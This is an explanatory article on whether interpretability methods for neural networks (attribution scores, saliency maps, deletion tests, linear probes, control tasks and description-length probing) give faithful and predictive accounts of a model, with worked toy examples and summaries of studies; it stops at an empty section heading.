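# Faithfulness and predictive validity of interpretability methods for neural networks

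## What it means for an explanation of a neural network to be faithful and predictive

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, why a neural network produces the outputs it does. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network's outputs fit the training data, and no one writes the network's rules by hand or labels what the weights do. An interpretability method produces an explanation of the network, which may be a set of scores, a diagram or a paragraph of prose. The explanation can misdescribe the network's computation, and it can hold for the inputs a researcher studied but fail on others.

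These accounts matter more now that the reasoning that language models write out before answering has become less dependable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) names the network's internal numbers as another place to look.

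### What the methods read and what they return

A network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes on a new list. An activation is the list that a network computes at one layer and position while processing an input.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The list starts out representing the token itself. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream equals the starting list plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A final step turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

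Because the stream is a plain sum, one could rotate it, along with all the weights that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. A single number in the list therefore need not mean anything, and researchers look for meaningful directions instead. A feature is a direction that they take to represent one property. Many neurons also share the stream's dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the preceding layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so the stream can carry information that no later layer uses.

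The main families of method return quite different things:

- An attribution method gives each part of the input, or each internal component, a score for its contribution to an output.
- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations, and it returns a verdict on one property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation from a few directions out of a large learned dictionary, and returns which directions were active and how strongly.
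- Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run, and returns the change in the output.
- An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe activations, and it returns ordinary sentences.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, which researchers had often conflated. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A system can easily have one quality without the other. For example, a text generator trained on explanations written by people and attached to a classifier will produce the kind of reasons people give, but nothing in its training makes those reasons match what the classifier computed.

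In their example of the harm, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. An unfaithful explanation may do the most harm when it is convincing. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 methods, cites experiments that support this concern. In these experiments, on predicting reoffending, college acceptance and credit, unfaithful explanations hid a model's reliance on race or gender and left users thinking the model was harmless.

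An explanation can help people without being faithful, so its usefulness is not a good test of its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that displays a heat map over the input words, supposedly marking the ones that mattered. The map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking maps, and they make better decisions. But every map is false, since the highlighted words had nothing to do with the output. The maps help only because how good they look correlates with whether the model is right.

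They conclude from this that tests of faithfulness should not use human opinions of an explanation, because anyone who could tell whether the explanation was true would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. That seems right for large models, but a researcher who builds a small network by hand knows its computation and can check an explanation against it.

People can take part in a test of an explanation if researchers score their answers against the model's own output. In forward simulation, an observer sees the input and the explanation but not the model, and tries to predict the model's output. An explanation can pass this test by revealing the output, so a harder version asks the observer to predict what the model will output on altered inputs. Researchers call the property this version tests counterfactual simulatability.

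Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation that leaves things out, so it will depart from the model's computation on some inputs. Anyone who looks hard enough will find a counterexample to any method, so finding one more teaches little. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. They left it to others to work out a formal measure.

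### Present, used, predictive

When a researcher reports that a model "represents" something, such as that a request is harmful, they may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the information is present in the activations. A stronger claim is that the network uses the information to produce its output. The strongest is that the researcher's account is good enough to predict what the network does on inputs that weren't used to develop the account.

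Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, bring to this a distinction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose "ladder" sorts questions into association, intervention and counterfactual. Take a model that refuses some requests, and write *h* for its activation at some layer. If the chance of refusal given *h* differs from the overall chance of refusal,

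p(refusal | h) ≠ p(refusal),

then *h* carries information about refusal. That is an association. An intervention overwrites *h* with a chosen value *h\** and lets the rest of the network run, which gives p(refusal | do(h := h\*)). If this differs from the ordinary rate of refusal, then changing the activation changes the behaviour under the conditions tested. A counterfactual concerns a single case: on this particular prompt, where the model wrongly complied, what change to *h* would have made it refuse? Pearl's rule is that evidence from a lower rung does not establish a claim on a higher one.

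Finding a property in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. Lyu and colleagues point out that a translation model may encode the grammatical structure of a sentence and still not rely on it to translate. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with properties such as tense and whether the subject is singular or plural. They varied whether the training task required a property, and probes recovered it about equally well either way. Even if the activation correlates with the refusal, some other concept computed in an earlier layer might drive both.

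Showing that a model uses a component does not guarantee accurate predictions of its behavior on new prompts. An intervention measures an average effect over the prompts tested. It can show that changing a component is enough to change the output, even though other components produce the same output on other prompts. Joshi and colleagues therefore hold that changing a model's refusals by an intervention does not show that the same mechanism will govern its response to new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.

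An explanation can predict a network's behaviour without identifying anything the network uses, as long as what it identifies correlates with something the network does use. For example, a person can often guess what a model will say next just from reading the conversation. A correct prediction therefore supports an explanation of the network's computation only to the extent that rival explanations would have predicted something else.

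Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the wording of each claim with what the procedure behind it could establish. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. This was a pilot study, and the count depends on how literally one takes verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use without meaning anything causal. Even when researchers mean nothing causal, newcomers who take these verbs literally will often be misled.

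### How to read the scores

Researchers who fit a probe or an SAE on one set of inputs should test it on held-out data, meaning examples they didn't use for fitting. This guards against a method that has merely memorised its examples, but not against much else, because the held-out examples usually come from the same source as the rest and share its accidental regularities. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a method was fitted on and those it is used on, such as another language, another format, or users trying to evade detection. For example, it occurs when a probe fitted on short factual statements is run on long conversations.

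Any score also needs a baseline, which is the score a simpler method gets on the same task. If a model refuses 95% of the test prompts, a predictor that always answers "refuse" is right 95% of the time but can't identify any of the prompts the model will answer. For methods that read activations, the most informative comparison is often with a transcript-only baseline, a predictor that uses only the text of the conversation. If this baseline does just as well, reading the activations hasn't improved the prediction.

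Many studies of detectors report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold or on how rare positive cases are, so it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to running one. If one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, a detector that catches 90% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others will raise roughly 55 false alarms for every dangerous conversation it catches.

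### A network with two numbers

A small example shows that one of these claims can be true while another is false. Let the activation be a pair (a, b), where each entry is +1 or −1, and let the network's output be the sign of a. The output does not depend on b, but a and b are always equal in the training data.

A researcher who doesn't know the rule trains a probe to predict the output from the pair. The two numbers are identical in every training example, so a standard training procedure that starts both weights at zero adjusts them equally at each step. The trained probe adds a and b and outputs the sign of the sum. The researcher also fits a dictionary to the activations. The training data contain only (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the directions (1, 1) and −(1, 1) are enough.

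Now the inputs change, and a and b become independent. Four activations are equally likely:

| Activation (a, b) | Seen in training | Network's output | Probe's sum a + b | Dictionary's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | + | 2 | (1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | yes | − | −2 | (−1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | no | + | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | no | − | 0 | (0, 0) |

The probe was right every time in training. After the shift, it is still right on the top two rows. On the bottom two it has a tie, and a random guess is right half the time, so its accuracy falls to 50% + 25% = 75%. Its AUROC falls less, to 0.875, because only one of the four equally likely pairings of a positive case with a negative one is a tie. Held-out data from the original source would not have revealed the drop, because a equals b there too.

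The training data also could not have shown which probe was better, because a probe that uses only a, one that uses only b and one that adds the two all score 100% in training. After the shift, they score 100%, 50% and 75%, respectively.

The dictionary gives a similar result. It reconstructed the training activations exactly, but the new activations (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are at right angles to its only line, so its best reconstruction of each is (0, 0). Every activation has a squared length of 2. The squared error is therefore 0 for half the activations and 2 for the other half, an average of 1, and the explained variance is one half (the share of the variation that the reconstruction recovers).

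Interventions work better, even using only training inputs. Ablating b (setting it to zero) never changes the output, while replacing a with its value from a run of the opposite sign always flips the output. These interventions work because they create combinations of a and b, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 1), that never occur in the training data.

But the researcher has to try the right intervention. Suppose they trust the probe and push activations along its direction, from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). The output flips every time, and they conclude that the network computes the sign of a + b. This account has passed a test of presence and what looks like a test of use, but it still doesn't predict the output for half of the shifted inputs. Joshi and colleagues describe the same error at full scale, where a direction that steers a model's behaviour may still mix several concepts together. Real networks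 are harder to study than the toy because the researcher isn't given separate axes like a and b to test.

### Falsifiable, reproducible, predictive

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, find the same problem in translation. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a gender, and picks the masculine *el*. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, a neuron that is active whenever the model produces *el* might detect doctors, which would point to bias, or male referents, which would not. Both explanations fit every training example, and their predictions differ only on sentences unlike the training data.

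Their remedy is to hold interpretability claims to three standards. A claim must be falsifiable, so that some specified test or intervention could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, so that the method finds the same mechanism across runs and under small disturbances, and the interpretation still holds on inputs from outside the original distribution. It must also be predictive, stating beforehand what should happen under given conditions. For example, a researcher who found that a model's directions for profession and gender were entangled could predict errors on sentences about female doctors and write the test set before anyone had seen such an error.

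The claim "this neuron detects doctors" can be falsified, because a sentence about a male nurse could refute it. Lee and colleagues think that many causal claims about features cannot. Intervening on a feature often alters several behaviours, the same intervention works on one input but not on a similar one, and several features may seem to control the same behaviour. It is then unclear what result would count against the claim.

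They rate four families of method, and none meets all three standards. Attention weights, the numbers that control how a transformer mixes information between tokens, fail all three. SAEs fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. Concept bottleneck models, which are built to make predictions through concepts chosen by experts, pass on falsifiability, get a "maybe" on reproducibility and fail on prediction. Probes pass on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and the pass for probes is generous. Repeating the two-number experiment on the same data produces the same probe, but the probe's reading does not hold after the change of inputs, so it fails their own wider definition of reproducibility.

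## Scoring which inputs mattered: attribution methods and their tests

In the two-number network, a researcher could learn what mattered by changing one number at a time. An image classifier may take more than 100,000 numbers as input, too many to test in every combination. Attribution methods score every input without that exhaustive search, and attribution graphs apply the same kind of arithmetic to a network's internal components. Most of the well-known tests of these scores date from 2018 to 2022, and later work has revised several of their conclusions.

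### Four kinds of score

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the output f changes when the input xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. For an image, the gradients give one score per pixel and together form a saliency map. But an input can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero if the output has levelled off at that input's current value.

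Integrated gradients gets around this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x̄, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Add the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and note how much the output changes when input i joins. The Shapley value is the average of these changes. With two inputs, and v(S) for the output when only the inputs in S are present, the first one gets

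φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})].

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies the Shapley value to machine-learning models. Its appeal is a uniqueness result, which *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) restates. Among methods that express the output as a sum of scores, only the Shapley value ensures that the scores add up to the output, that missing inputs score zero, and that an input's score never falls when its contribution stays the same or grows. But a network can't run with an input missing, so whoever applies SHAP must choose what replaces it.

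Attention weights are available without extra computation because a transformer already calculates them. But a weight shows only how much one token's position draws from another, not what information it draws or how later layers use it. After the first layers, each position also already holds information from other tokens. In 2019 Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*, and Wiegreffe and Pinter responded with *Attention is not not Explanation*. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) attribute the length of this dispute partly to the lack of an agreed meaning of "faithful".

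A small example shows how much the scores can differ. Suppose a network rates loan applicants by f = min(x₁ + 2x₂, 2), where x₁ is income and x₂ is savings, so the rating stops rising at 2. An applicant at (1, 1) gets a rating of 2, and the baseline applicant at (0, 0) gets 0.

At (1, 1) the sum is 3, which is over the cap, so both gradients are 0. On the line from the baseline the sum is 3α, which reaches the cap at α = 2/3. The gradients are 1 and 2 up to that point and 0 after it, so integrated gradients gives 2/3 and 4/3. For the Shapley values, income contributes 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, while savings contribute 2 if added first and 1 if added second.

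| Score | Income | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop when that input alone becomes zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 3/2 | 2 |

All four rows are correct answers to different questions. The baseline matters just as much. If the applicant is compared with someone at (1, 0), who has the same income but no savings, integrated gradients gives income 0 and savings 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, lists the choices behind such scores, including what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, and which path to take between the two.

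### Randomising the weights

Researchers often judged saliency maps by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this can be badly misleading. They computed a map for a trained image classifier, then replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map at each step. A map that stays the same once all the weights are random can't reflect what the network learned.

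Scrambling layers of the network changed the maps made from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while carrying the gradient back through the network, produced the same map however many layers were scrambled. A second test used a network trained to memorise shuffled labels, which reached over 95% accuracy on the training set but performed at chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

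Integrated gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, though the signs of the scores lost almost all correlation with the originals as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline remained because the formula multiplies by x − x̄, which is the image itself when the baseline is black, so some of the bird shows up whatever the network computes. An edge detector, which uses no network, makes maps that look much like some of these.

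*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the randomisation test. On images, every method that left the gradients unmodified changed its explanations when the weights were randomised, which supports the original split. But the test can only reject a method, because a wrong explanation can also depend on the weights. Some of the change may also be noise, since random weights can make the gradients more erratic.

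### Deleting the inputs with the highest scores

A more direct test is to delete the top-ranked inputs and see whether the output collapses. For text, researchers often report two numbers. If r is the set of highlighted words in a text x, and f is the model's confidence in its original answer, then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r), and sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone).

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near zero. In the loan example, highlighting savings gives a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. Highlighting income gives a comprehensiveness of 0, although income alone would produce half the rating. If one input can substitute for another, deleting just one of them may not change the output.

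A worse problem with deletion is that a network's accuracy can fall because the altered images are unlike those it was trained on, even if the deleted pixels were unimportant. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced a classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs blanked in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there. The first network failed largely because the pictures were unfamiliar, and a deletion test would have made a random ranking look as if it had found the important pixels.

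Their remedy, remove-and-retrain, works as follows:

1. Score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, five times over, and average its accuracy. The lower the accuracy, the better the ranking.
4. Compare the result with a random ranking and with an edge detector.

They first checked the procedure on synthetic data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, using a deliberately backwards ranking. The ranking looked good without retraining, but when the model was retrained, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs had been removed. This is the correct result, because a backwards ranking removes the 12 uninformative inputs first.

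On three image datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking at every level of deletion. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores over noisy copies of the image, didn't help. Its variants SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both did far better than random. Plain gradients had passed the randomisation test, so the two tests measure different things.

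Later work gives reasons to doubt that remove-and-retrain results measure faithfulness. The test evaluates a retrained network rather than the one the scores describe. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that the test measures which inputs matter to a model's accuracy, rather than to a particular prediction. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered finished maps without consulting the model or the data. These changes could not add information about the model, but they often improved the maps' results. Song and colleagues traced the improvement to the test's bias towards blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a case in which smoothing a map raised its result to the level of the leading methods.

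The bias makes sense, because a network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours but not a whole missing animal. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that the two winning methods tended to remove whole objects. Blurriness can't explain why the other methods did worse than a random ranking, though, since a random mask is about as scattered as possible. A likelier reason is that their masks follow edges, so the new network can detect the object's shape from the outline of the deleted pixels.

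### What to put in the hole

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so many researchers prefer to keep the original network and look for a better way to fill in the removed pixels. A blank patch is unlike anything in the network's training data. Filling the gap smoothly from the surrounding pixels avoids this problem but may restore the information that was removed, as when a gap in a tiger's coat is filled with more stripes.

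Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, try to avoid both with Adversarial Information Masking. They make a second copy of the input by nudging every value, within a fixed limit, in the direction that increases the network's error. They set the limit so that the complete copy brings accuracy down to about chance. Then they swap values from this copy into the original, once starting with the highest-ranked inputs and once with the lowest. The score is the average gap between the two accuracy curves:

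gap = (1/K) Σₖ [Acc(lowest first, k) − Acc(highest first, k)] / [Acc(original) − Acc(all replaced)]

A random ranking should get a gap of zero, so random rankings can be used to test the filler. Across six kinds of input from images, audio and brain-wave recordings, the average gap for random rankings never exceeded 0.003 with the adversarial filler, but reached 0.088 with smooth filling and 0.126 with zeros. The adversarial filler also ranked attribution methods most consistently in 30 of 48 set-ups, compared with 10 for smooth filling and 8 for zeros. On ImageNet, however, smooth filling was more consistent for all three networks.

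For all six kinds of input, the attribution method that scored best with the adversarial filler did not score best with either of the other two fillers. On audio spectrograms, plain gradients had the best gap of any method with smooth filling (0.657), but their gap with the adversarial filler was 0.003, about the same as a random ranking's.

The new answer may not be right. The altered copy comes from the network's own gradients, so the test probably favours scores based on the size of the gradient. Four of its six winners are scores of that kind with the signs removed. Hsieh and colleagues also note that consistent rankings can still be biased, and that they haven't tried transformers or language models.

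### The impossibility theorem

Even when attribution scores are computed exactly as their formulas specify, they may not show how a model's output responds to a small change in one input, such as whether slightly more savings would raise or lower an applicant's rating. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for a large class of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, the scores can be no better than guessing at answering such questions.

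The class consists of methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline: Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, every input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

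The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range the question is about, as an all-black image nearly always does. It also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Models with a single input illustrate the argument. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the applicant's value is 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises three times as steeply, from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, and then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Completeness requires the input's score to be f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both models. But at x = 1, increasing the input slightly raises A's output and lowers B's.

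The general proof constructs two models with matching scores for any two local behaviours. It leaves both behaviours unchanged near x and changes the functions farther away until the scores match. If there are other inputs, the models can ignore them, and linearity then determines the score. Someone who sees only the score can't tell the two models apart. Whatever rule they use, their guaranteed rates of correct answers on the two kinds of model add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

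The theorem concerns the worst case, and Bilodeau and colleagues grant that real networks, which nobody trains to make attribution methods fail, might be better behaved. They therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested attribution methods on two tasks: identifying which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and identifying whether the output was sensitive to an input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. On the five tabular datasets, plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better. No method did much better on the three image datasets, but the tasks there concerned single pixels, which few people would ask about, so the tabular results seem more informative.

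A better reply is that these scores measure something else. Under Shapley's way of averaging, savings do account for 3/2 of the applicant's 2 points over someone with nothing. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* stresses, this is a theorem about the method, and no experiment could overturn it. People make mistakes when they infer more than this from the scores. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival in the trial, which doesn't follow.

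Attribution scores are enough to answer some questions. All the usual methods recover how a linear model responds to changes in its input. The gradient is also reliable when the change is small enough. In other cases, it is often simplest to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a ten-pixel watermark and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases where the watermark matters, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together.

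*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still give no information beyond the prediction. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) deals with correlated inputs, like a and b in the two-number network. If two such inputs have equal effects, then for any model that ranks one above the other, an equally accurate model ranks them in the opposite order. So a ranking may describe one trained model correctly and still be a poor guide to what matters in the data.

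### Do the maps help people predict a classifier?

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether people learn anything from looking at a map, which none of the above settles. In each of three rounds, their 1,150 online participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new images. While studying, some participants also saw attribution maps from one of six methods. Others saw no maps, or maps unrelated to the classifier. Nobody saw maps during the test, so the maps couldn't give away the answers.

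There were three tasks. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, another sorted leaves from two plant families, and a third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. After screening, each task had about 240 participants, some 30 for each kind of map. Accuracy in the last round was:

| Task | No map | Unrelated map | Best of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% (GradCAM) |
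| Leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 86.3% (SmoothGrad) |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 48.5% | 62.6% (gradient × input) |

Over all rounds, three methods helped significantly with the huskies and three with the leaves, but only SmoothGrad helped significantly with both. No method helped significantly with the foxes. The husky result is the most impressive, because people learned a rule about the classifier that carried over to new images.

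Colin and colleagues also compared each method's usefulness with its score on a deletion test. The deletion score didn't predict usefulness, and if anything the relation was slightly negative. Colin and colleagues take this as evidence against using faithfulness measures to guide the field. But they used deletion without retraining, which Hooker and colleagues had shown can give a random ranking a good score, so the problem may be the measure rather than faithfulness itself.

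Their explanation for the foxes is that a map shows where to look but not what to look for. If the classifier focuses on the ears of both species, people can't learn from a highlighted ear which ear shape belongs to which fox. The measurements are consistent with this, since the maps helped least where the highlighted regions of the two classes looked most alike. The explanation is plausible, but with only three tasks it is still a guess.

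### Foundations or more methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues think explainability researchers have wrongly built methods before deciding what the methods should achieve. They had a language model classify 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and its answers matched their own in 88% of 25 checks. About 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined a goal for explanations and 11% included a user study. More than half claimed to evaluate faithfulness.

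They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. About 71% had used attribution methods, covering 16 techniques, and 44% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Even so, about three-quarters found the tools at least moderately helpful. The paper warns that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that people can like explanations they misunderstand.

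They aren't asking for a pause, and they exempt work on model internals that aims at scientific understanding. They want papers to define their goal precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, and test explanations on the task they are meant for. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) isn't sure whether the field has made any quantifiable claims about models that have held up. He hopes for a shared benchmark that could do for interpretability what ImageNet did for computer vision.

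One objection is that deep learning also found its methods first and still lacks the theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that rising accuracy gave deep learning a clear signal of progress, and that explainability has no such signal. Critics could reply that this is too pessimistic, since GradCAM raised people's scores on the huskies from 63% to 84% without any agreement on what an explanation is. SmoothGrad-Squared, one of the two winners in Hooker and colleagues' test, was an unpublished variant that happened to be the default in some open-source code.

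Critics could add that research on evaluation fragments as easily as research on methods. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups, with no agreed protocol among them. *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2025) calls the state of evaluation "pre-paradigmatic" and proposes a single measure to unify it, but so far this only adds to the existing measures. The call for refutable claims is harder to reject, because the problem with Guided Backpropagation came to light only through a test that the method could fail. Prediction experiments like Colin and colleagues' meet that demand and also show progress, without needing a settled definition of an explanation.

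## What a probe's accuracy shows about the network

Probes, which read one property from a network's activations, take little compute to train and are often right more than 95% of the time. Such a score does not show that the network relies on the property, because the probe may have learned to compute the property itself, or the network may carry the information without using it.

### Training a probe

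To train a linear probe for truth, a researcher:

1. collects statements and labels each one true (y = 1) or false (y = 0);
2. runs the network on each statement and saves the activation h from one layer and position, leaving the network's own weights fixed;
3. fits a list of weights w and an offset b by logistic regression, so that p(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)) is high for true statements and low for false ones;
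4. scores the probe on statements that it was not fitted on.

The weights w define a direction, and the probe measures how far h extends along it. Some researchers instead use a small neural network, which can also detect patterns that don't lie along a single direction.

The choice of layer often has little effect on a probe's score. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, probed three current models at ten depths. The layer they picked in advance, a little under halfway up the network, came within 0.004 AUROC of the best layer in every model. Peak accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where a network uses a property. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe on Chameleon-7B could tell navigation puzzles from logic expressions almost perfectly at every layer, but intervening had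 its largest effect at one particular layer.

A text has many tokens, so the researcher must also decide which activations to read. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) scored every token and kept the highest score, which suits a concept that could appear anywhere in the text. Sadeghi and Becker got better results for both truthfulness and sentiment by reading only the last token, probably because a reader can't judge either until the text is complete.

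### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Suppose a probe is trained to predict part of speech. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word from its activation could memorise each word's tag. It would score well even if the network had computed nothing about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45 and kept it fixed, so that "dog", say, might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words. They then defined

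selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags.

For the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, the results in per cent were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the 1,000-unit probe can memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because the word is easier to identify from it.

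Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they don't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same random tag, so the best possible probe just memorises the tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags. This made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests found it the most selective. An activation that identifies the word contains all the information the control task needs, so a high control score isn't entirely due to the probe.

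A control works best when it tests for the specific shortcut a researcher suspects. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes outperform this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they use information other than position.

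Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure that includes the effort of reaching it. Imagine two people who both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. The sender transmits a first block of labels without help, both people train the same probe on it, the sender uses that probe to encode the next block, and so on. The total is

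L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations),

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probe trained on everything sent so far.

For example, the first 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels might take 100 bits to encode. If the probe has by then found a simple rule and gives each correct label a probability of 0.99, the other 900 take about 13 bits, for a total of about 113. If the probe has to memorise the labels and can only guess until it has seen 500, the total is about 507 bits, though the finished probes may be equally accurate.

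On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, a modest gap. The code lengths were 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, using a version of the method that includes the probe's weights in the code length. On the layer below, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter code (163 against 267 kilobits). The code lengths were stable across ten probe designs, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to search for selective designs.

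### Information that the network does not need

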